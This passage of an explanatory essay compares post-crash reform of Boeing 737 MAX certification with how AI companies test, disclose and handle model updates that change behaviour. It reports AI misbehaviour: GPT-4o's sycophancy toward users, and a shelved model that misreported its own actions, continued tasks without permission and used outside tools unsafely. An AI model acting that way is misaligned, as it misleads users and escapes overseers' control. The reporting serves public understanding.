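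O'Connor did not believe the government risked losing the case, because it already had Boeing's confession. He was probably right about the facts of the conspiracy, which Boeing could hardly have denied in court. But the government might have failed to prove that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement. In an October 2024 court filing, Boeing had argued that it could seek dismissal because it had complied with the agreement, in which case the government would have had to drop the charge. A judge might have agreed, since the breach concerned factory records and the Department itself credited Boeing with considerable improvements.

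A fine of twice the gain discourages a company that cares only about money if it thinks it is more likely than not to be caught. The 2021 penalty, equal to the gain, would have discouraged such a company only if it was certain of being caught. Boeing paid much more in total because it also compensated families and airlines, but those payments resulted from the crashes. If neither aircraft had crashed, the AEG might never have learned of the wider range of MCAS, and Boeing would probably have kept the savings.

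The penalties and the money for families in both agreements total about $1.4 billion, less than a tenth of Boeing's estimate for the cost of the grounding. The cost of a grounding therefore gives a company that expects a crash a stronger reason to be honest than these payments do, but a company that thinks a crash very unlikely will discount both.

The reforms may do more, because they bear directly on the failure to tell the AEG about the 2016 redesign. Boeing had no central compliance office when Forkner was dealing with the AEG. It created one in 2020 and has since adopted compulsory training in being open with regulators and rules on how staff communicate formally with them. The 2025 agreement also requires the company to report any evidence that its employees have defrauded a regulator or an airline. O'Connor objected that no independent monitor would check these measures, and the Department's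 own finding in 2024 that the first set of promises had fallen short supports him.

The deterrent is even weaker for individual employees. Prosecutors charged only Forkner, and the jury acquitted him. The 2025 agreement does not protect individuals from prosecution, but the usual five-year limit on federal charges has passed for anything done before the crashes.

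## 2020 to 2026: new rules for changed aircraft

The criminal case dealt with what Boeing's employees told the FAA. Regulators had begun to examine a separate problem, the rules for approving changed aircraft, more than a year before prosecutors filed the charge.

### The international review and the 2020 Act

The Joint Authorities Technical Review sent its findings to the FAA in October 2019, seven months into the grounding. Its first recommendation was that the FAA and foreign regulators revise the changed product rule. Assessment under the rule starts from a list of changes, which suits a longer fuselage better than it suits MCAS, which was dangerous because of how a sensor, a computer, the tail and a surprised crew interacted. The panel wanted regulators to assess every change against the whole aircraft, counting its pilots and mechanics as part of the system. It also wanted criteria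 for recognising when an old design can no longer incorporate the safety improvements in newer rules, so that the manufacturer would have to redesign it or apply for a new type certificate.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, less than six weeks after the FAA lifted the grounding order. Several of the act's provisions correspond closely to episodes in the MAX's history.

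Section 105 of the Act requires the maker of a large airliner to tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path or speed without a command from the pilots, including how that system can fail. The maker must also disclose any handling fault that would break the rules without software to correct it, and any failure that it expects to be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA must then make sure that pilots' manuals describe the system and explain how to respond when it goes wrong. All of these requirements would have applied to MCAS. Boeing broke no specific rule when it kept the ten-second simulator result to itself, but a maker would now probably have to disclose the failure behind such a result.

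The Act caps the civil penalty for knowingly withholding this information at $1 million per violation, the amount Boeing promised Southwest per aircraft. The FAA could find several violations in one programme, but the fine alone is unlikely to deter a large manufacturer.

Congress also restricted how makers can use light training requirements to sell aircraft. The U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements* now obliges the FAA to review a maker's training proposal independently. Until the FAA has set the requirements, the maker may not offer a buyer a rebate or other financial incentive tied to training, or make assurances about training without a "clear and conspicuous disclaimer". The Southwest clause would therefore be unlawful today, and Boeing's 2014 press release about simulators would need a disclaimer. But a maker can still choose Level B as a design objective and tell every customer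 about it. Boeing's 2014 slide for Ethiopian Airlines already had a small caveat, so the effect of the disclaimer rule depends largely on how strictly the FAA defines "conspicuous".

The same part of the code requires a manufacturer to show that it has assumed realistic pilot reaction times, based on test data or another form of validation and on what human-factors experts generally accept. Boeing's four-second assumption would have been hard to defend under this requirement. However, the requirement applies only after the FAA issues regulations under another section of the Act.

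Another provision protects the company employees who check compliance on the FAA's behalf. The company must report interference with them to the FAA, along with the results of any investigation. Interference means either blatant or egregious conduct, such as threats or harassment, or giving these employees other duties that conflict with their checking. The authorized representative who accepted the 2013 plan for describing MCAS did so without being threatened, so the provision might not have applied.

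### The alerting deadline

From 27 December 2022, the Act also barred the FAA from approving an airliner unless its cockpit alerting system distinguished between warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to deal with first. In 2014 the FAA had excused the MAX from similar standards because of the cost, but the Act no longer allowed such exceptions.

Two versions of the MAX, the short MAX 7 and the long MAX 10, were running late and going to miss the deadline. According to AviationPros, Boeing could abandon the MAX 10, of which it had already sold several hundred, or modify the cockpit. Modifying it would take time and money, and airlines would have to train MAX 10 pilots separately. Some airlines might buy the Airbus A321neo instead.

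Boeing publicly defended its position on safety grounds. Broderick and Norris reported in *Boeing Reiterates Risk In 737-10 Alerting Addition* that Boeing executives were adamant that keeping the last two versions like the earlier ones was less risky than upgrading their alerts. The Allied Pilots Association, the union of American Airlines' pilots, opposed giving Boeing more time, arguing that modern alerts, with proper training, would help crews identify a failure and choose the right response.

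Boeing had used the same argument when it asked for the 2014 exception, and it has some merit for an airline whose pilots move between versions. But the argument could justify keeping an old system indefinitely, because each aircraft built with that system adds to the number that the next version must resemble, and so the case for keeping it gets stronger with time. The union's view is more persuasive for the long term, though it doesn't account for the years in which pilots would have to work with both systems.

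Congress mostly gave Boeing what it wanted in a spending law enacted two days after the deadline. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Congress had agreed to waive the deadline, and others called it an extension. The law goes further than an extension because it sets no later date. The alerting requirement does not apply to any application filed before 27 December 2020, including those for both aircraft.

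In return, Congress required the whole MAX fleet to be fitted, at Boeing's expense, with a "synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system" and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing was already planning both for the MAX 10, and Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* noted that many people had expected fleet-wide upgrades anyway.

The deadlines are counted from the MAX 10's approval. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), published in the Federal Register on 15 December, sets out how the agency will apply them. One year after the approval, the FAA may no longer issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX that lacks the required safety enhancements. Three years after the approval, nobody may operate a MAX without them. The FAA said it would certify the equipment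 on the MAX 10 first and then on the other versions, check that Boeing sends airlines the instructions in time, and monitor the work on aircraft registered in the United States.

The retrofits weaken Boeing's argument about commonality, because improving the old aircraft along with the new one can give pilots both the improvement and the similarity. But cost limits this approach, because a software check and a switch are much cheaper to add to a fleet than a new alerting system, which Boeing once priced at more than $10 billion. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 can keep using the older kind of alerts for as long as airlines fly them.

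### What the additions do

Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software checks on the angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose. Each check tests whether a vane is behaving as expected at that moment of the flight. For example, the vane should briefly swing to a high reading as the nose lifts at take-off, then settle near zero once the aircraft has gathered speed. A vane that jumps to a very high reading and loses its heating current has probably hit a bird, as American and French investigators thought happened on Flight 302.

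If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its reading or substitutes a default value. The pilots' main displays show "AOA FAIL" and identify the faulty side. Until now, pilots have had to work through a long checklist to find that out. If a false reading still gets through, they can pull a switch to stop the stick shaker. Canada's regulator demanded the switch because it thought the shaker's constant noise and vibration made flying safely harder.

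Boeing's engineers also searched several million flight records from the NG and the MAX and said the new checks would have caught every sensor failure they found. This is good evidence that the checks catch familiar kinds of failure, but weaker evidence for kinds that have not happened yet.

### Approval of the MAX 7 and MAX 10

The FAA approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after a review that it said had taken almost a decade (FAA, 2026). The agency said it had required updates to the flight-control software and the alerting system, and a new engine anti-ice system because the old one could overheat the engine inlet. It also said it had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other novel areas. This was a change from 2016 and 2017, when it handed parts of the stabilizer analysis back to Boeing.

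The FAA certified the MAX 10 next, on 20 October. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reported nearly 1,000 test flights and called the MAX 10 the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act. By then, the Act no longer required modern alerting for applications as old as the MAX 10's. The retrofit periods began with this approval and end in October 2027 for newly built aircraft and October 2029 for the rest.

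Airlines were still waiting for the aircraft in early December. Boeing had 1,555 orders for it, more than 30 per cent of the MAXs it had left to deliver. *At Long Last, Boeing’s 737 Max 10 Is FAA-Certified* (Daleo, 2026) reported that the first customer, the Canadian airline WestJet, expected a delivery early in 2027. Foreign regulators no longer automatically follow the FAA's approval. *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reported that Canadian officials had been flying their own tests near Seattle and expected to finish in early 2027. European regulators were also in the final stages of their review.

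The FAA's training board compared the MAX 10's handling with the MAX 8's in May and June 2026, and evaluated the new angle-of-attack system in a Boeing simulator that does not move. In a draft revision of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* for the 737, the board found that Level A training, the lowest level, was enough for that system and for the MAX 10's different landing gear. The MAX 10 has the same type rating as every 737 since the first.

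Level A is defensible for the sensor system because a pilot who had never read the bulletin would still see a plain message identifying the failed vane. The harder case is a pilot who is used to that message and moves to an older MAX without it, a change the board did not evaluate. Ground training must cover the differences between the two checklists, and the simulator training from 2020 still applies to the older aircraft, but airlines may have both kinds in service until October 2029.

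The draft also lists the experience of the eight pilots in the evaluation, who came from the United States, Canada and Ireland and had between 2,600 and 35,000 flight hours. The board noted that it had no such records for any earlier 737, so nobody can check how typical the pilots in the 2016 MAX tests were. Recording pilots' experience is a useful reform that takes little effort. Even so, the least experienced of the eight had about seven times as many hours as the first officer of Flight 302.

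Pilots must now also train for a single fault that sets off several alerts at once, and learn to decide which alert to deal with first. Boeing had not tested this situation for MCAS.

### Reopening the changed product rule

Section 117 of the Act required the FAA to re-examine how it approves changed aircraft. In 2021 the FAA set up a working group of regulators from several countries, which made its recommendations in September 2022. In April 2024 the FAA chartered the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee to turn the recommendations into workable criteria and to judge whether the rule needed amending.

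The FAA's charter called for members with balanced viewpoints and closed the meetings to the public. In practice, most members came from industry, with officials from the FAA and foreign regulators in support. The charter required members to record any dissent and the reasons for it, and both committee reports include the members' ballots in an appendix.

The two groups disagreed about when a change is large enough to require a new type certificate. The regulators had drafted measurable criteria, any one of which could be enough. In its 2024 report, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee preferred to consider several factors together, so that a large increase in weight, for instance, would not by itself require a new certificate.

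The regulators also wanted to measure each change against a fixed "reference type design", separate from the version that the maker is modifying. In a long-lived family, a maker can keep every step small by comparing each version with the last one, but a fixed reference shows the total change. The committee accepted the idea but asked for exceptions. It wanted makers to be able, in some cases, to have a newer reference design approved on the same certificate, or to exceed the limits with justification. It also wanted relief for products that regulators had already approved or were reviewing, which would presumably protect the existing 737s.

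The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee came close to accidentally loosening the test for "significant" changes, which trigger current rules for the affected areas. Its draft definition of a "product level change" referred to the aircraft's key operational *and* design characteristics. In August 2025 the regulators objected that a maker could read this as requiring both, and that the definition would probably add subjectivity and might lead to fewer findings of significance. The committee said it had not meant that, and in the addendum of 8 July 2026 it replaced the phrase with "product key characteristics".

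The addendum would make three main changes to the treatment of "significant" changes:

- The three existing tests would stay, but the definition would tie them more clearly to the aircraft as a whole.
- Earlier design changes would still count, but revisions to the rules would no longer influence the classification.
- Makers would have to keep rechecking which areas a change affects as the design develops, and widen the list when a rule applies broadly.

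The third would help most with a case like MCAS, because Boeing made MCAS far more powerful late in the programme. The committee also asked the FAA to set out how it would handle public notice and comment when it excuses a manufacturer from a rule because compliance is impractical. The public had no chance to comment on the 2014 alerting exception.

The FAA had not proposed a rule based on these recommendations when the committee submitted its addendum, almost seven years after the international review. The committee's charter expired a week later. This is slow, though the original changed product rule took 14 years from the first task force until makers had to comply.

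### Making current standards cheaper to meet

The FAA moved faster on a different proposal, *Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization*, which it published on 26 June 2026. The proposal would update many of the standards that airliners must meet. The FAA described it as deregulatory and expected it to cut the cost and time of certifying new and changed aircraft without reducing safety. The savings would come from fewer exemptions, special conditions and findings of equivalent safety. The agency later extended the comment period.

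If current standards become cheaper to meet, a maker gains less by keeping old ones, so the proposal could reduce the pressure that the changed product rule creates. But writing a special condition makes FAA engineers look closely at a novel feature. Little scrutiny is lost when a general rule replaces conditions they have written many times. The risk is that they might look less closely at a feature that resembles the familiar ones but works differently, as MCAS resembled speed trim.

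### The Heron, ten years later

If the maker of the Heron, the invented airliner with new engines and handling software, applied in 2027 instead of 2017, some of its choices would be different.

| The maker's choice | Application in 2017 | Application in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a rebate if pilots need a simulator | Allowed | Unlawful until the FAA sets the training |
| Advertise Level B training early | Allowed | Allowed with a clear disclaimer |
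| Present the software as a small addition | Possible | Must disclose what it does and how it can fail |
| Leave the software out of pilots' manuals | Possible if the FAA agreed | Not allowed |
| Keep the old cockpit alerts | Possible | Not allowed unless they meet the 2020 standard |
| Keep weight and thrust increases below 10 per cent to avoid current rules | Possible | Possible |

Leaving the software out of the flight manual used to help the Heron's maker claim the exemption for "secondary" changes. The new rule requires the manual to describe the software, so the maker no longer gains anything by arguing that pilots don't need to know about it.

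The manufacturer still draws up the first list of differences from the old aircraft and produces most of the cost estimates. It now has to disclose more about a feature like MCAS, but it has almost as much financial reason as before to keep the design close to the old one so that training stays short.

Cockpit alerts are the exception, because the law applies to amended certificates as well as new ones. A maker that applies for another version of an aircraft with old-style alerts must now replace them, even if every pilot then needs new training. By Boeing's estimate, the change could remove much of the saving from developing another 737 instead of a new aeroplane. The law also gives makers a reason to keep building their existing versions, or to ask Congress for another exemption like the one Boeing won in 2022.

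## 2023 to 2026: AI models that change behaviour after release

Under the 2020 Act, an airliner manufacturer must tell the FAA what its automatic systems do and how they can fail. To do this, it must be able to find out. A Boeing engineer could have described the whole 2016 redesign of MCAS on one page. People at Boeing misjudged how the redesign would affect the aircraft in flight, but they could always look up what had changed.

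A company that updates an AI model can list what its engineers did, but it cannot tell from that list how the model's behaviour will change. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, each line of a traditional program serves a clear purpose, whereas a model may have hundreds of billions of parameters that its developers often cannot match to particular behaviours. The same parameters produce a recipe, a legal summary and a reply to someone in distress, so an adjustment meant for one can alter the others. To find out what has changed, the company has to sample the model's answers, and it must guess beforehand which questions to ask.

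### How a small change spreads

In one common form of further training, the company has the model write answers to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval makes up 20 per cent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. Raising that share to 40 per cent puts the flattering answer ahead, at 0.72 to 0.68, so training then favours flattery in such cases even though nobody has asked for it.

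The effects of a reward can also spread beyond the conversations it was meant for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced ChatGPT's new habit of putting goblins and gremlins into its metaphors to training for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for this personality tended to score answers with these creatures above other answers to the same problem. Nerdy replies made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. During training, the creatures also became more common, by almost the same proportion, in answers written without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thought this happened partly because some answers containing the creatures had been used as examples in later training.

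One new line about tone or length in a system prompt can affect every answer, because the prompt is part of the input each time. A fault in the serving software can also spoil an unchanged model's output, for instance by choosing the wrong next word or discarding part of the conversation.

Customers who use a model through an alias can receive any of these changes without doing anything. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same alias. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The size of such shifts is uncertain because none of the studies of this kind that the paper reviews reports the smallest change its method could detect.

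### Was ChatGPT getting worse in 2023?

By mid-2023 many users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got worse since its release that March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions on the same questions and found some very large differences.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84% correct | 51% correct |
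| Writing code that worked exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Writing code that worked once extra text was gone | 52% | 70% |
| Answering opinion-poll questions | 97.6% answered | 22.1% answered |
| Answering questions it was supposed to refuse | 21% answered | 5% answered |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct |

The older model, GPT-3.5, instead improved on prime numbers, from about 50 to 76 per cent. To check how much of the difference was chance, Chen and colleagues put the opinion questions to each version of GPT-3.5 twice. Between the two runs, 2.8 per cent of the March version's answers changed, and 7 per cent of the June version's. Between the March and June versions, 27 per cent changed.

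Many readers took the study as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. A model acquires most of its abilities in the first, very expensive stage of training, which companies do not repeat. They regularly do further training, which is much cheaper and changes which abilities the model displays in response to a particular request.

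Narayanan and Kapoor made a strong case against two of the tests. The first version of the study counted code as a failure if the model added anything to it, and the June model wrapped its code in formatting marks. The prime-number test used only primes. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, they found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was really checking whether the number was prime.

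Chen and colleagues then revised the paper. When they scored the code again without the added text, the collapse became an improvement, though of only nine problems out of 50. They also added 500 composite numbers, and the March model still scored 84 per cent. This does little to rebut Narayanan and Kapoor, who had left out composites with small factors, because the revised test drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A model that rejected only these, and called everything else prime, would score about 84 per cent. The March model could therefore have reached its score with very little arithmetic, although the researchers found its reasoning mostly sound in a sample of eight answers.

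The study still found changes that matter to customers. The June model often ignored an instruction to reason step by step, and software that ran GPT-4's code directly would have stopped working, even though the model could still program. OpenAI offered fixed snapshots at the time but kept each for only a few months.

The size of the measured change also depends on the test. ChatLog, an earlier project that recorded ChatGPT's answers over time, found that most shifts on common benchmarks were less than 5 per cent. OpenAI denied that it had deliberately made GPT-4 worse to save money, and Zaharia said that he and his co-authors were not suggesting it had.

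### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness by the following May. The April 2025 update became notorious for flattering users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger to a person who asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder.

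OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this account "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

According to the second account, the update combined several adjustments, including changes to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that together the adjustments had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that memory sometimes made the flattery worse.

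Before the launch, the company had three kinds of evidence about the new model's behaviour:

- **Offline tests**, which run a model through prepared questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- **A user trial**, in which a small number of people received the new version, suggested that they liked it.
- **Expert testers**, staff who spend time talking to each new model, were less comfortable. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

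Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no tester explicitly flagged it and no pre-launch test measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI launched the update despite a few people's unease because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The trial was a poor check on this fault. It measured whether users approved of the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to win that approval, so a more flattering model could be expected to do well on both. The offline tests did not depend on users' approval, but they did not cover flattery. The testers' unease was the only warning, and OpenAI launched despite it. A company that wants people to keep using its product has an obvious reason to trust a trial in which they seem pleased, but nothing in either account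 shows that anyone recognised the danger and ignored it for commercial reasons.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had decided that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the update for up to five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

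It then promised to block a launch over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the numbers looked good and the only evidence against the model was someone's judgement. It would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try new versions early, and give more weight to its own testers' views. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

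### What became of the promises

The best evidence that OpenAI kept its promise on blocking launches came in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quoted the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that drew on an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. According to that report, the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. Because giving up a launch is expensive, the decision is more convincing evidence than a policy document. But no customer yet depended on GPT-6.1,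 so the cancellation is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles smaller updates to a model already in use.

The goblins are a more ordinary case. OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. "Goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT, but the company did not find this alarming. It found the cause only after GPT-5.4, in early 2026. It then dropped the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees noticed the creatures as soon as they tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and the company released it with an added instruction to suppress them. That was a sensible response to a harmless quirk, but it shows that a known fault can reach users once an expensive training run has begun, and that a company can suppress a fault with an instruction while the tendency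 remains in the weights.

The promise to announce subtle changes is harder to judge. OpenAI's public changelog, *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), describes scheduled tasks and the use of signed-in websites in its entry for 25 August 2026. Features like these are easy to announce because someone designed them, but an unintended shift in tone can be listed only after somebody notices it. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that it was "continually iterating" on its models, so its scores for older ones might differ slightly from those published earlier. The warning is honest, but it does not identify what has changed. ChatGPT-5's reversal under an unchanged name suggests that customers still had reason to run their own checks.

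### Grok's instructions, 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on his social network, X. In the early hours of 14 May 2025 somebody changed its system prompt, and Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", as it had for a similar incident in February. The company's statement, which IT-Online reproduced, said the change had bypassed its review process. xAI promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

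Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had brought back old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that the update was live for 16 hours before the company switched the chatbot off.

To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran experiments that included removing parts of the instructions. They identified three lines, which Willison (2025) quotes. One instructed Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct, another to understand a post's tone and reflect it in the reply, and the third to answer like a human and keep the exchange engaging. None of them refers to Jews or Hitler, and a reviewer could have read them without predicting the result, because matching a post's tone is harmless when the post is friendly.

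xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that over the 4 July weekend the company had also edited Grok's published prompt, telling it to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims. xAI did not publish enough to show how much this line contributed. Publishing the prompt let outsiders notice the edit, but it protects people only if the published text contains everything the model receives, and xAI said the harmful lines had come through a different piece of software.

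### Complaints about Claude and Codex

Between August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had become worse. The company found three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models (InfoQ, 2025). The first sent requests to the wrong servers and, in the worst hour, on 31 August, affected 16 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. The second, a wrong setting on some servers, corrupted answers from three models for between four and nine days. The third affected the small model Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It came from a flaw in the compiler, the software that translates the model's code for Google's TPU chips, and interfered with the choice of the next word. Each fault had different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Because the faults were not in the models themselves, choosing a fixed snapshot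 of a model would not have protected a customer.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was reducing quality to save money. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes the company's reply that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

A second wave of complaints, in March and April 2026, concerned Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three separate changes:

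| Change | Dates | What Anthropic's tests had found beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten long waits | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower ability and much shorter waits on most tasks |
| Clearing old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing wrong |
| A limit of 25 words between steps and 100 words in final answers | 16 to 20 April | Nothing wrong after several weeks |

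The second change contained a programming error. The software should have cleared the old reasoning once but did so at every later turn, so Claude kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated reviewers missed the mistake, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. The word limit was deliberate and meant to shorten answers, but it also made the code worse. Anthropic discovered this only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop.

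Anthropic had said that it never intentionally degrades its models. The first change fits poorly with that statement, because the company knowingly gave up a little ability for speed, but it told users about the change inside the product and let them switch back. Anthropic said it made the change because of long waits and users' limited allowances. Less reasoning also saves computing power, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company was working to add capacity. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's own costs also influenced the decision. The company told Fortune that it had been transparent and had documented the causes in full. It has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to roll out changes more gradually if they might reduce ability.

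OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about Codex the previous autumn. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that the team, despite having full access to the system, found no single large fault. It attributed the decline to several smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour. Some of the shifts came from new features such as compaction, which condenses a long session to make room for more work.

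### Who knew, and when

| Case | When the company knew of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Not established |
| Grok, May 2025 | Learned later, by its own account, after someone bypassed review |
| Grok, July 2025 | Learned later, but had itself added a similar instruction days before |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Some testers had doubts beforehand; the company recognised the problem after release |
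| Claude serving faults, 2025 | Learned later |
| Codex, autumn 2025 | Learned later |
| Claude Code, reasoning default, 2026 | Knew beforehand and told users of the change |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning and word limit, 2026 | Learned later |
| GPT-5.5's goblins, 2026 | Knew before release and added an instruction to suppress them |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Knew beforehand and cancelled the release |

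No company in the table has admitted withholding a serious fault that it already knew about, as Boeing admitted its two employees had done. However, Congress and prosecutors obtained Boeing's internal messages, whereas most of what is known about these updates comes from explanations the companies chose to publish, usually after users had complained. For example, OpenAI's first account of GPT-4o did not mention the testers' doubts, and readers learned of them only because the company decided to write a second.

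## 2023 to 2026: which AI updates get tested and reported

AI companies have to decide which model changes to test thoroughly for faults. The largest companies explain in their safety frameworks how they make this decision. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all moved from fixed numerical thresholds towards their own judgement.

### Triggers for a full round of tests

The early frameworks measured change in "effective compute". A model usually performs better if its developer trains it with more computation, but better methods can produce the same gain with less. Effective compute counts both, so a model that performs as if it had been trained with four times the computation has four times the effective compute, however its developer achieved the gain.

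| Company | Early trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 times the effective compute, or three months of further training (2023), later six months (2024) | A model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks the company has publicly analysed (2026) |
| OpenAI | Twice the effective compute, or a major advance in methods (2023) | A plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address (2025) |
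| Google DeepMind | 6 times the effective compute, or three months of further training (2024) | Regular tests of its most powerful models, and of any that seem to have made an exceptional jump (2025) |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff compared each model with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. They treated it as "notably more capable" if automated tests in risky subjects showed a fourfold gain in effective compute, or if six months of improvements from further training had accumulated. If a model met neither condition, no further testing was necessary, although a designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could order it. Small updates since the last assessment therefore added up, as they do under the changed product rule for aircraft. Three updates that each multiplied effective compute by 1.6 would together exceed the fourfold threshold,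 since 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 is about 4.1.

The six-month limit was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) lists its revisions and the reasons for them, and admits that it finished a round of tests three days late in 2024. It said the extra days had produced better tests, and that it was lengthening the interval to avoid rushed work. This is a fair reason, because a hurried tester may miss some of what a model can do. But Anthropic doubled its own deadline after missing it, and nobody outside the company could refuse the change.

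In February 2026 Anthropic dropped both numbers. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, whatever it releases in between. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the risks are significantly greater. It still publishes system cards with new models.

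Anthropic's explanation is that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. Anyone inside the company could check whether a model had passed a fourfold increase in effective compute, though that is a crude guide to whether it can help someone build a weapon. But people can disagree about whether a model is "significantly more capable", especially when a launch is waiting on the answer.

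OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every "frontier" model the company plans to release, and any major change in how people can use an existing one, such as letting customers train it further. It covers smaller updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model derived from one below its danger thresholds, for instance by training a smaller model to imitate it. This saves a lot of repeated work, but a company has to do some testing to discover an unexpected increase, and smaller updates get the full tests only if the company has already seen one.

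### Who decides, and about which dangers

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, settles doubtful cases. It makes recommendations that the company's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision and report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic has also promised to hire outsiders about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

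These arrangements depend on staff whose jobs the company controls. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

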